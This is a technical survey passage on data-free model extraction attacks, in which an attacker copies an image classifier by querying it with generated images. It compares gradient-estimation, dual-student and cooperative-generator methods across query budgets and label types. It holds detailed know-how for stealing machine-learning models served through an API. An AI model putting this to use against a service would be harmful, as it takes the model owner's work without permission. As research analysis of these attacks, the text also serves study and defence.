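Each iteration uses 2,048 queries, of which 1,408 go to estimating the generator's gradient and 640 to training the student. A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 iterations. Replay adds ten student steps to each iteration without using any more queries.

Truong and colleagues also take one generator step and five student steps, but use a batch of 256 and a single direction, so an iteration costs $256 \times (2 + 5) = 1{,}792$ queries. The student's share of the budget is

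$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G}$$

which is 5/7, or 71%, with one direction and 5/16, or 31%, with ten. From a budget of 20 million, the student trains on 14.3 million images in the first case and 6.25 million in the second.

Using more directions takes fewer queries per slope. One direction takes two queries for one slope, while ten directions take eleven queries for ten. But those slopes are all for the same image, and neither attack trains the student on the answers from the generator's phase. Most of those answers would add little because the images in each group are nearly identical, but the student could at least use the answer for the original image.

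### The same estimator without a generator

*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) has no generator and applies the gradient estimate directly to the images. It starts from smooth random colour gradients and adjusts each image to raise the teacher's probability for a chosen class, stopping when that probability reaches 0.999 or after 2,000 steps. Each step uses eight directions, and a running average smooths the estimates.

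They also restrict the directions by drawing a $4 \times 4$ colour pattern of 48 random values and enlarging it to the size of the image, instead of drawing 3,072 random values. Once the teacher's probability reaches 0.5, they switch to $8 \times 8$ patterns. Using patterns reduces the number of dimensions the estimate has to cover, but the estimate can't detect changes in fine detail.

With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, making 40,000 images took 36.1 million queries, or about 900 per image. Training the student took another 8 million, because the teacher labeled a newly altered version of every image in each of 200 passes. The student reached 88.0% accuracy. Truong and colleagues' generator attack reached 88.1% with the same kinds of network and 20 million queries, less than half of the 44.1 million used here.

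The difference may be partly because a generator carries what it learns from one image to the next, while Mukherjee and colleagues start each image from scratch. The comparison is rough, because their images aren't adjusted to the student's mistakes, and they report the student's best test accuracy across all passes through the data. With 200,000 images, the student's accuracy rose to 91.3%, but making them took 161 million queries.

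### How much accuracy the estimate loses

Kariyappa and colleagues repeated their attack with the victim's exact gradients. They used reduced budgets of 1.25 million queries for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, 10 million for GTSRB and 20 million for CIFAR-10. Exact gradients raised the student's accuracy by 3.8% on average. At 30 million queries the difference was negligible.

The 3.8% gain from exact gradients may overstate the harm done by estimation error. Exact gradients need no queries, and Kariyappa and colleagues don't specify whether the saved queries were used to train the student. If those queries were, the student trained on about three times as many images, and some of the gain came from that.

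Another reason for the negligible difference at 30 million queries may be that, at least on the easier datasets, the attack had nearly levelled off by then, leaving little for better gradients to improve. In the conference version of the paper, Kariyappa and colleagues cut the budgets for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN to 5 million queries. Accuracy was 81.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 93.9% on SVHN, compared with 82.9% and 94.3% at 30 million.

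Services that explain their predictions give the attacker another way to get exact gradients. Some explanations consist of the gradient of the victim's output with respect to the input, which indicates how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack that uses these explanations instead of estimating the gradient. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, its student reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the existing method. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports 91.6% for the same attack and budget. It also lists 81.1% with 2.5 million queries, about the same accuracy as the reproduced estimation attack reached with 20 million.

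The gain of nearly 12 points probably exaggerates the value of exact gradients, since the 80.6% baseline is well below the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues reported for their own attack. Measured against 88.1%, the gain is about four points, close to the five-point gap between their student model and the one Fang and colleagues distilled with exact gradients.

Beetham and colleagues measured the gradient error directly, as the distance between the true and estimated gradients after scaling both to length 1. On both generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs, the forward-difference estimate was further from the true gradient than a gradient computed from two students without querying the victim. But almost any useful signal would be closer, because an estimate from a single random direction should be about 1.40 from the true gradient, and a vector at right angles to it is 1.41 away. The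 researchers also measured the distance for one image at a time, whereas the generator learns from many.

### Can a single direction be enough?

Truong and colleagues counted the queries their attack needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. Dividing each count by the number of queries per iteration gives the number of generator updates.

| Directions | Queries per iteration | Student's share | Queries to reach 85% | Generator updates by then |
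|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,792 | 71% | 10.0 million | about 5,600 |
| 3 | 2,304 | 56% | 10.0 million | about 4,300 |
| 5 | 2,816 | 45% | 16.3 million | about 5,800 |
| 8 | 3,584 | 36% | 13.8 million | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 31% | 20.0 million | about 4,900 |

Using ten directions multiplies the queries per iteration by 2.3 but reduces the number of updates by only about an eighth. Eight directions needed fewer queries than five, so differences of a few million queries may be due to chance. Still, the table gives no evidence that better gradient estimates save more queries than they add in this attack.

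Truong and colleagues think gradient estimates made from few queries work because a new student gives the generator little useful signal. If so, it makes sense to use few queries on the generator early and spread the queries over the run. They also suggest first training a rough student on public images and then improving it with the generator, but they don't test this.

Their most direct test of the estimate flipped its sign at random half the time. Apart from step-size error, an unflipped estimate from one direction always has a positive component along the true gradient, however small. With random flipping, the estimates average to zero, and the student never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

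Truong and colleagues conclude that very inaccurate gradients are good enough as long as they are "in the correct direction". The result supports this, but the flipped estimates may also have done harm themselves, because Adam's rescaling would keep the generator's weights moving at random. Comparing with a fixed generator would show how much of the failure came from this random movement.

Kariyappa and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions with the same reduced budgets as in their exact-gradient test, and found that one direction wasn't always enough. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better students. On GTSRB, accuracy improved from 20 directions to 5 but fell at 1. On CIFAR-10, it improved from 20 to 10 but fell with fewer than 10. At 30 million queries, the number of directions made little difference.

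Truong and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn with very few directions, but Kariyappa and colleagues report only a loss of accuracy. There is still a real conflict on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries. Ten directions were the best of the four settings for Kariyappa and colleagues, while in Truong and colleagues' attack ten directions only just reached 85% by then and one direction reached 88.1%. The two attacks differ in several ways:

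| | Kariyappa and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement loss | KL divergence | $\ell_1$ distance between logits |
| Generator's optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Generator's initial learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Replay | Ten student steps per iteration | None |
| CIFAR-10 victim and student | ResNet-20, 22-layer wide residual network | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 |

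The optimiser is a likely cause. An estimate from one direction is about three times as long as an average of ten, because less of the error cancels. Stochastic gradient descent takes steps in proportion to that length, so a learning rate that suits ten directions may be too high for one. Kariyappa and colleagues don't mention adjusting the learning rate. Adam largely removes the extra length by rescaling the gradient. With its usual settings, it also averages roughly the last ten gradients, so ten updates with one direction each work somewhat like one update with ten directions.

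Replay may also matter because it lets the student learn more from each stored answer, so Kariyappa and colleagues lose less by using queries on the generator. Batch size has a smaller effect in the same direction, since a batch of 256 images provides twice as many slopes per update as a batch of 128.

The KL divergence can't be the whole explanation, because Truong and colleagues' student still learned from a single direction with the KL divergence, though less accurately. Kariyappa and colleagues ran their attack with and without replay but don't report whether replay changes the best number of directions. Neither paper changes only the optimiser, so which difference matters most is still unknown.

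### Noise in one player's moves

In the two-player game, the estimation error affects only the generator's update. With $\xi$ as the error after backpropagation through the generator, the updates are

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \eta_G\left(\nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal{L} + \xi\right), \qquad \theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \eta_S \nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}$$

Training on random batches also adds noise to both the generator's and the student's gradients, but the student's gradient is exact for the images in its batch. A bad generator step can produce easy or repetitive images, which may teach the student little, but the victim's outputs for those images are still correct training targets. The same error in the student's own updates would directly make the copy worse.

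One reason an estimate 89 degrees from the true gradient can be useful is that the errors are random and partly cancel over many estimates, while the small component along the true gradient adds up. In an idealised case where every image needs the same change, the average of 3,072 single-direction estimates has an error about as large as the true gradient. A batch of 256 provides that many estimates in 12 updates, and Truong and colleagues' full attack makes about 11,000 updates. Real conditions are less favourable, because different images need different changes and the best changes to the generator shift as the student trains.

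The error also shrinks when the true gradient does. To a good approximation, a single estimate is

$$\hat{g} \approx d\,(g \cdot u)\,u$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, so if $g$ is zero, so is the estimate. If the student matched the victim on and around every generated image, the noise wouldn't push the generator away from that solution. Near the solution, though, Adam scales small gradients up again, so the generator can keep making sizeable random moves even when little disagreement remains.

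The noise still affects the student indirectly, because the student trains on whatever the generator produces. If the generator improves slowly or moves in the wrong direction, it finds fewer of the inputs on which the student and victim still disagree, so a low training loss is even weaker evidence of a good copy. Using more directions to estimate the gradient would reduce this problem but leave fewer queries for training the student. Nguyen and colleagues think the estimation takes too many queries for the attack to be practical, and many later methods train the generator without estimating the victim's gradient.

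## Generator objectives that leave the victim out

Some methods train the generator on the outputs of one or two students and query the victim only for labels. This saves the queries otherwise needed to estimate the victim's gradient. It also makes an attack possible against services that return only the top class, because a hard label has almost no gradient to estimate.

### Why hard labels break the original objective

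A victim that returns hard labels divides the space of images into regions, with one label for each region. Inside a region, a small change to the image leaves the label as it was, so the derivative of the victim's output is zero. On the boundary between two regions the output jumps and has no derivative. If the victim returns class $c$ for an image $x$, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

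$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log S_c(x), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{\nabla_x S_c(x)}{S_c(x)}$$

everywhere except on a boundary. The gradient depends on which label the victim returned, but contains no information about where that label would change.

Suppose both networks classify an image as a cat. Gradient ascent changes the image until the student predicts "dog". If the victim's boundary lies in the same place, the victim now returns "dog" as well, and the two networks still agree. With soft labels, the victim's gradient would have shown its "cat" probability falling along with the student's.

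Forward differences don't help, because the label almost never changes over such a small step. When it does change, the estimate is enormous. If the loss jumps by 1, dividing by the step length of 0.001 and multiplying by the 3,072 dimensions gives a vector with a magnitude of about 3 million.

*MEGA* (Hong, Huang and Chen, 2022) reports that an earlier attack, DaST, treats the victim's output as a constant, so it doesn't need to estimate the victim's gradient. DaST's generator is still trained to maximise disagreement between the student and the victim, but it uses only the part of the gradient that passes through the student.

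Hard labels reduce the student's accuracy more on some datasets than on others. When Beetham and colleagues ran Truong and colleagues' attack with soft and hard labels, the student's accuracy was lower with hard labels by 1.5 percentage points on SVHN and 36 on Fashion-MNIST.

### One student in place of the victim

In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, gave the generator a different aim. They pick a random class $y$ for each noise vector and want an image that the victim would assign to that class, reasoning that images resembling the training data should get similar predictions. The natural loss is the cross-entropy between $V(G(z))$ and $y$, but its gradient has to pass through the victim. They replace the victim with the student:

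$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathrm{CE}\big(S(G(z)),\, \hat{y}\big) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{s}_j \log \bar{s}_j$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is $y$ smoothed by moving a little probability from the chosen class to the others, and the sum is a class-entropy term computed from the student's average predictions $\bar{s}_j$. The generator minimises this loss, so it learns to produce images that the student classifies easily.

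Each epoch starts with a freshly initialised generator, which trains for ten rounds against the current student. The attacker saves the generator's images and queries the victim for their labels. The student then trains on these labels, with extra weight on images where its prediction differs from the victim's and on images whose adversarial versions get the same label from both networks. Checking the labels of the adversarial versions takes additional queries.

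This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' remark that the teacher's part of the gradient is essential while the student is untrained. A randomly initialised student can't guide a generator towards images of cats, so the generator will find whatever patterns happen to raise the student's "cat" output. But Fang and colleagues wanted to find hard samples, and at the start of an attack nearly every image is hard. The victim's label is a correct training target even for a meaningless pattern, so the student can learn enough from poor images to start giving useful gradients.

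An untrained student can't ensure that the victim's labels vary. The class-entropy term could spread a batch evenly over the student's ten classes while the victim classifies every image as a frog. The student would then learn little except to predict "frog". Fang and colleagues' remark therefore probably still holds as a warning about wasted early queries, though an attacker with hard labels has no gradient from the victim to use instead.

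Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted a student for preparing adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with 60,000 queries, their student reached 61.9% accuracy, and 98.0% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the victim. When each attack was limited to 250,000 hard-label queries and used one standard method of making adversarial examples, theirs fooled the victim 99.2% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Truong and colleagues' attack and 34.4% for DaST. Removing the class-entropy term lowered their success rate by about five percentage points, more than removing either of the extra weights did.

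The accuracy figures are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that Truong and colleagues' attack reached only 43.9%. They give its budget as 400 million queries in the text, but their plot stops at 4 million, which also fits their claim that their own method needs 3.75% of that budget. When Beetham and colleagues ran the same attack with soft labels, it passed 75% accuracy after 4.9 million queries. The new method also did worse when others tested it. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, ran it with 50,000 hard-label queries and got 39.5%.

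### Two students that disagree

Beetham and colleagues' method, Dual Students, keeps the search for disagreement but moves it away from the victim. The attacker trains two students, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the same images and the same victim labels, and the generator maximises the difference between them:

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\lVert S_1(G(z)) - S_2(G(z)) \rVert_1\right]$$

The attacker has the weights of both students, so this gradient is exact and costs no queries.

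The justification takes two lines. If both students matched the victim on an image, then $S_1(x) = V(x) = S_2(x)$ and they would agree with each other. So if they disagree, at least one of them differs from the victim. The triangle inequality gives the size of the error:

$$\lVert S_1(x) - S_2(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert S_1(x) - V(x) \rVert + \lVert S_2(x) - V(x) \rVert$$

When two students disagree, at least one must differ from the victim by at least half of their disagreement. If the students differ by 0.8, at least one of them differs from the victim by 0.4 or more.

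The inequality still holds with hard labels, where $V(x)$ has a 1 for the top class and zeros elsewhere, but the error may only be a lack of confidence. If one student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, they disagree even though both have the right top class.

The training loop follows Truong and colleagues' schedule of one generator step and five student steps. The victim labels images only for the student steps, so each iteration uses five queries for every seven in the original attack. After training, the attacker averages the two students' predictions.

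Beetham and colleagues ran both attacks with the same query budgets, 20 million for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 million for the other datasets. The victim was a ResNet-34 and the students were ResNet-18s.

| Dataset | Truong and colleagues, soft labels | Dual Students, soft labels | Truong and colleagues, hard labels | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
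| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2% | 91.2% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 96.4% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 93.2% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 91.3% | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

Dual Students does at least as well in every comparison, and its lead is usually larger with hard labels. Some of the lead may come from averaging two networks, which often improves accuracy by itself. A fairer test would also average two students trained with Truong and colleagues' generator.

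Beetham and colleagues also counted the soft-label queries that each attack needed on CIFAR-10. The last column below is five-sevenths of the original attack's count, which is what Dual Students would need if its only advantage were that its generator steps don't query the victim.

| Accuracy reached | Truong and colleagues | Dual Students | Expected from free generator steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
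| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.57 million | 3.49 million |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.54 million | 5.01 million |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 6.43 million | 8.26 million |

Up to 80% accuracy, the whole saving in queries comes from generator steps that don't query the victim. The images seem to be better only above that level. This fits Fang and colleagues' worry about untrained students, since two poorly trained students may disagree for reasons that have little to do with the victim.

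The method can also work when the attacker doesn't know how many classes the victim has. Beetham and colleagues added an output to the students each time the victim returned a new label. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, this gave 75.0% accuracy, less than four points below the result when the number of classes was known.

### When both students make the same mistake

Disagreement between the students proves that one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Here are two images that the victim classifies as cats, with only two classes for simplicity:

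| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's output (cat, dog) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First student's output | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second student's output | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Disagreement between the students | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of both students' distances from the victim | 4 | 0.5 |

The second image scores higher on the generator's objective, even though the students would learn far more from the first. The example shows that raising the disagreement doesn't ensure that one of the students is moving further from the victim, although Beetham and colleagues write that it does. The disagreement is a lower bound on the sum of the two errors, so it can rise while the sum falls.

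How often this matters depends on how closely the students' mistakes coincide. Suppose each student misclassifies 20% of images in a ten-class problem, independently of the other and with all wrong classes equally likely. At least one student is wrong on 36% of images, and both choose the same wrong class on only 0.44%. Disagreement would then miss about one in 80 of the images that at least one student gets wrong. If the students always made the same mistakes, it would miss all of those images.

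Real students fall in between. They share an architecture and see the same images and labels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. However, when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies that differed only in their random seeds, the copies agreed much less often on random pixels than on test images. Students evidently differ a lot on unfamiliar inputs, so the generator can find many inputs on which they disagree. This may also lead the generator to produce noise, where disagreement is common but matters little for accuracy on photographs.

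In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) also train two students. They note that the students could in theory agree completely on wrong predictions, which would leave the attack stuck. They report that this never happened in their experiments, and suggest retraining from a different random start if it did. But an attacker with no test images would have trouble recognising the failure, because two students in complete agreement look the same whether they are right or wrong.

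### Two students and a hundred classes

Dual Students has no class-balance term, and with hard labels it reached only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where Beetham and colleagues found that its generated images covered the classes unevenly. DFMS-HL, which has a class-balance term but no disagreement term, reached 35.8% in their tests.

DisGUIDE combines the two ideas. Its generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{std}\big(S_{1,k}(x_i),\, S_{2,k}(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{s}_k \log \bar{s}_k$$

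up to constant factors. The first sum measures disagreement and extends easily to more than two students, and the second is the class-entropy term. Nguyen and colleagues' 2025 attack uses the same pair of terms. DisGUIDE takes one generator step for each new batch of queries, and after training on that batch the students train on three more from a store of earlier queries. Rosenthal and colleagues also turn one in eight generated images grey, which they found helps with hard labels.

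| Victim and labels | Queries | Victim's accuracy | DisGUIDE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 77.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 77.7% | 62.0% |

These are averages over five runs. The victim in the last row is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the students. Against a ResNet-34, the victim Beetham and colleagues used, hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 58.7%. That is six times the figure for Dual Students, and it took half as many queries. Both methods train the generator on disagreement between two students, so other differences between the methods must account for most of the gap.

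It is less clear which ingredient matters most. On CIFAR-10, grey images add 2.4 points with hard labels, and replaying five batches instead of one adds about 0.7 with soft labels. Neither gain is nearly large enough to explain the CIFAR-100 result, so class balance is the most likely explanation. Rosenthal and colleagues took the rival attacks' accuracies from the original papers instead of rerunning the attacks, so their reported lead over DFMS-HL is weaker evidence than Beetham and colleagues' side-by-side results.

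### Generator and student on the same side

Hong and colleagues see the contest between the two networks as the source of the trouble. In their method, MEGA, the generator and student lower the same loss. The generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log \max_k S_k(G(z))$$

which is small when the student is confident about the image, whatever class it predicts. This is DAFL's one-hot term with the student in place of the teacher. It doesn't ask for any particular class, whereas Zhang and colleagues' generator does.

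The student minimises the cross-entropy $-\log S_c(x)$, where $c$ is the victim's label. If the student already predicts $c$, then $S_c(x)$ is its largest probability and the two losses are equal. If the generator then raises the student's confidence, it also lowers the student's loss, as long as the victim's label stays the same.

MEGA draws one set of noise vectors and reuses it throughout. In each round, the generator turns the whole set into images, the victim labels them, and the student trains on them repeatedly until its loss stops falling. The generator then trains to turn the same noise vectors into images that the student classifies more confidently. Hong and colleagues prove that the student's loss converges, assuming that after each round of training the student predicts the victim's label on the generated images, and that the next images raise the confidence of both the student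 and the victim.

The proof gives little reason to think the copy is accurate. A falling loss is even weaker evidence here than in the min-max attack, because MEGA's generator lowers the loss by making the images easier. A few simple patterns that both networks classify with certainty would bring the loss close to zero, even if the student could not classify photographs.

With hard labels, MEGA's student reached 89.4% on MNIST and 52.0% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 68.7% and 33.1% for DaST. It needed 340,000 queries on MNIST and 480,000 on Fashion-MNIST. MEGA did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST with soft labels, at 48.9%, even though soft labels should give a student more information. Perhaps its images limited the student more than the labels did.

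The accuracy curves for Hong and colleagues' method rise smoothly, while those for the min-max attacks swing up and down. Their comparison of final accuracies is less convincing, because they report 15.9% for Truong and colleagues' attack on Fashion-MNIST with soft labels, while Beetham and colleagues got 85.2% from 2 million queries. Hong and colleagues used small convolutional networks and report that tuning the attack's settings didn't help, but such a large gap suggests the attack wasn't working properly in their setup.

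### Moving easy images to the boundary

In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to copy a victim's robustness as well as its accuracy. Their victims have had adversarial training, which means they were trained on adversarial examples to resist such inputs. A student can copy that resistance only if its decision boundaries closely follow the victim's.

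This attack separates image generation from student training. The generator's loss is almost the same as Zhang and colleagues', with a randomly chosen class and a class-entropy term, and the attacker adjusts the noise vectors along with the generator's weights. Each epoch adds one batch of images to a memory bank. Generating the images requires no queries to the victim.

In the student's stage, the attacker draws images from the bank and alters each one to make the student less certain. Ten small steps change the image to raise the entropy of the student's prediction:

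$$x \leftarrow x + 0.03\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(S(x))\big), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k \log S_k$$

The attacker sends the image to the victim only after this, and the student trains on the returned label. So the generator makes images that are easy for the student, and the attacker searches for difficult ones afterwards, one image at a time.

Yuan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that pushes the student's output towards equal probabilities for every class. They argue that the earlier method gathers images at the point where all the classes meet, while raising entropy spreads them along the boundaries. Their formulas don't support the distinction. With $u$ as the even distribution, the earlier method minimises

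$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k \log (K S_k) = \log K - H(S)$$

Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the entropy. Yet in a test with real images, switching back to the earlier objective lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 48.3%. This may be because their code computes the divergence in the opposite order. That version heavily penalises a near-zero probability for any class, so it would push images towards the common meeting point, as they describe.

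With 38.4 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, the student got 77.9% of ordinary test images right, compared with 82.6% for the victim. On adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the student scored 39.5% and the victim 47.9%. Yuan and colleagues kept the same generator and tried other ways of training the student:

| How the student trains | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
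|---|---|---|
| High-entropy images | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Images pushed towards equal probabilities | 74.2% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial examples labelled by the victim | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial training on the generated images | 36.2% | 11.4% |

Since the generator is the same in every row, the large differences come from what the attacker does with the generator's images. Halving the number of queries lowered ordinary accuracy by two to four points, depending on which setting was changed. These accuracies aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 results for other attacks, because adversarial training made this victim much less accurate.

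### Does the student already know the answers?

Pei and colleagues object that cooperative generators waste queries. A generator that minimises the student's classification loss makes images that the student classifies with high confidence. The victim will probably give them the same label, so the student learns little from these queries.

A student learns little from an image if it already gives the victim's class $c$ a high probability $S_c(x)$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the student's logit for that class is $S_c(x) - 1$. If the probability is 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. If it is 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, fifty times larger. But if the student is 99% sure of a different class, the gradient is at least 0.99 in size. Images the student is confident about are therefore wasteful only when it agrees with the victim, which happens more often as training goes on.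 Early in an attack, they could even expose confident errors that two students would share.

Pei and colleagues' own method, QEDG, keeps the classification loss and adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),\, y\big) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}\big(S(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The variance is over the student's $K$ class probabilities, so lowering it makes them more even and should move the image towards a decision boundary. The last term pushes images of the same class apart to spread them along the boundary. The method is still cooperative in that the generator looks for images of a chosen class using only the student.

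Pei and colleagues recognise a weakness in the variance term. With ten classes, the variance is 0.09 when the student is certain, 0.04 when it is split evenly between two classes, and 0 when it rates all ten as equally likely. On its own, the term therefore favours the single region where all the classes meet, rather than the boundaries between pairs of classes.

It is also weak next to the classification loss. Pei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 after tests on MNIST. The table gives the combined loss for different levels of confidence in the chosen class, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine:

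| Student's probability for the chosen class | Classification loss | Classification loss plus 5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The lowest loss is still at complete confidence. The variance term removes most of the incentive to raise confidence from 0.9 to 1.0, but it doesn't move a confidently classified image back to the boundary. Only the term that pushes images apart could do that.

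QEDG also gets more from each label. When the student and victim agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and trains the student on the new version with the old label, without another query. Pei and colleagues found that the victim usually gives both versions the same label. When the two networks disagree, the student trains on the original image with five times the weight.

Pei and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10:

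| Parts included | Without flips and rotations | With flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extra generator term | not reported | 31.9% |
| Variance term | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Term pushing images apart | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| Both terms | 38.8% | 43.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from pushing images apart. The variance term lowers accuracy in two of the three comparisons and raises it by 1.9 points in the complete method. So the evidence for making images diverse is much stronger than the evidence for moving them to the boundary.

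They also ran several other attacks with hard labels, a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 student:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 queries | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 30,000 | 43.9% | 200,000 | 22.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50,000 | 39.5% | 400,000 | 20.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 million | 34.8% | 2 million | 15.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | 250,000 | 12.4% | 2 million | 20.2% |
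| DaST | 250,000 | 11.9% | 2 million | 17.3% |

QEDG's rivals had larger query budgets, so its lead is real if the reruns are sound. There is some reason to doubt the reruns, because Truong and colleagues' attack scored 20.2% on CIFAR-100 in them with 2 million hard-label queries, but only 6.9% in Beetham and colleagues' test with 20 million.

The comparison also covers only the start of the min-max attack, since 250,000 queries allow about 140 iterations, compared with about 11,000 in the full attack. An attacker limited to tens of thousands of queries has good reason to choose a cooperative generator, but a student with 44% accuracy is a poor replacement for a classifier with 95% accuracy. With millions of queries, generators that use disagreement between two students give better results, especially when they also balance the classes.

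## Keeping generator and student in balance

In most of these attacks, the generator and student train towards opposite goals. Each update to one network changes the problem the other has to solve, so training may never converge. Researchers try to keep the two in balance mainly by controlling how many steps each network takes and how large those steps are.

### Opposed steps on a simple function

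The difficulty appears even in a game where one player chooses a number $x$ to make $f(x, y) = xy$ small and the other chooses a number $y$ to make it large. The only saddle point is $x = y = 0$. If either number is zero, the other player can't change $f$.

The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $x$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

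$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1.01. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$, so the distance has grown by about 64%. A smaller step slows the growth, but no step size reverses it. The combined step $(-y, x)$ is always at right angles to the line back to the saddle point, so the players move around it and drift slightly outwards.

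The drift disappears if the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$$

The quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ then stays exactly constant, so the points follow an ellipse that is almost a circle and never converge to the saddle point. From a start at $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the saddle point stays between 0.976 and 1.026, and one circuit takes about 63 steps.

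Giving $x$ five steps for each step of $y$ doesn't help. While $y$ stays fixed, $x$ moves five times as far, and the path becomes an ellipse a little more than twice as long as it is wide.

### The same problem in GANs

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a tiny GAN that behaves this way. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by $\psi$. With the simplest loss, the objective is $\psi\theta$, which is the $xy$ game. The discriminator pushes $\theta$ towards 0, but its slope $\psi$ is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots.

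They prove that simultaneous steps move away from the solution at every learning rate. For alternating steps, the behaviour near the solution depends on

$$\alpha = \sqrt{n_g n_d}\; h\, |f'(0)|$$

where $n_g$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of generator and discriminator steps, $h$ is the learning rate, and $f'(0)$ is the slope of the loss function at zero. When $\alpha$ was below 2, the players circled in their experiments, and above 2 the solution is unstable. Five steps to one with $h = 0.1$ and a slope of 1 gives $\alpha \approx 0.22$. The update ratio therefore changes the speed and shape of the cycle, but no ratio makes this GAN converge.

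A penalty on the discriminator's gradient helps training converge. In the $xy$ game, the equivalent is to subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$ from the second player's objective, so that its update becomes $y + \eta(x - y)$. The penalty acts like friction, and with simultaneous steps of 0.1 from $(1, 0)$, the distance from the saddle point falls below 1% of its starting value within 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to larger GANs, provided that training starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the real data exactly.

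The penalty has to pull the gradient towards zero. MAZE-PD is the version of Kariyappa and colleagues' attack for an attacker with 100 real images. Its critic has a penalty that pulls the gradient's length towards one instead, and a critic of that kind doesn't converge in the tiny GAN.

However, Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that such critics have worked well in practice, so failure on the toy problem doesn't imply failure on images. Their image experiments agree better with the theory. Training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse on ImageNet and on large photographs of faces, while a zero-centred penalty kept training stable. The tendency to circle and the value of damping therefore seem to carry over to deep networks, but the guarantees are much less applicable because they hold only near a solution and assume steps without the noise of random batches.

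An extraction attacker can't simply apply a GAN's gradient penalty to the student, because it would pull the student away from matching the victim. The penalty does no harm in a GAN because the discriminator is flat at the solution, but the solution of the extraction game is a student equal to the victim, which isn't flat.

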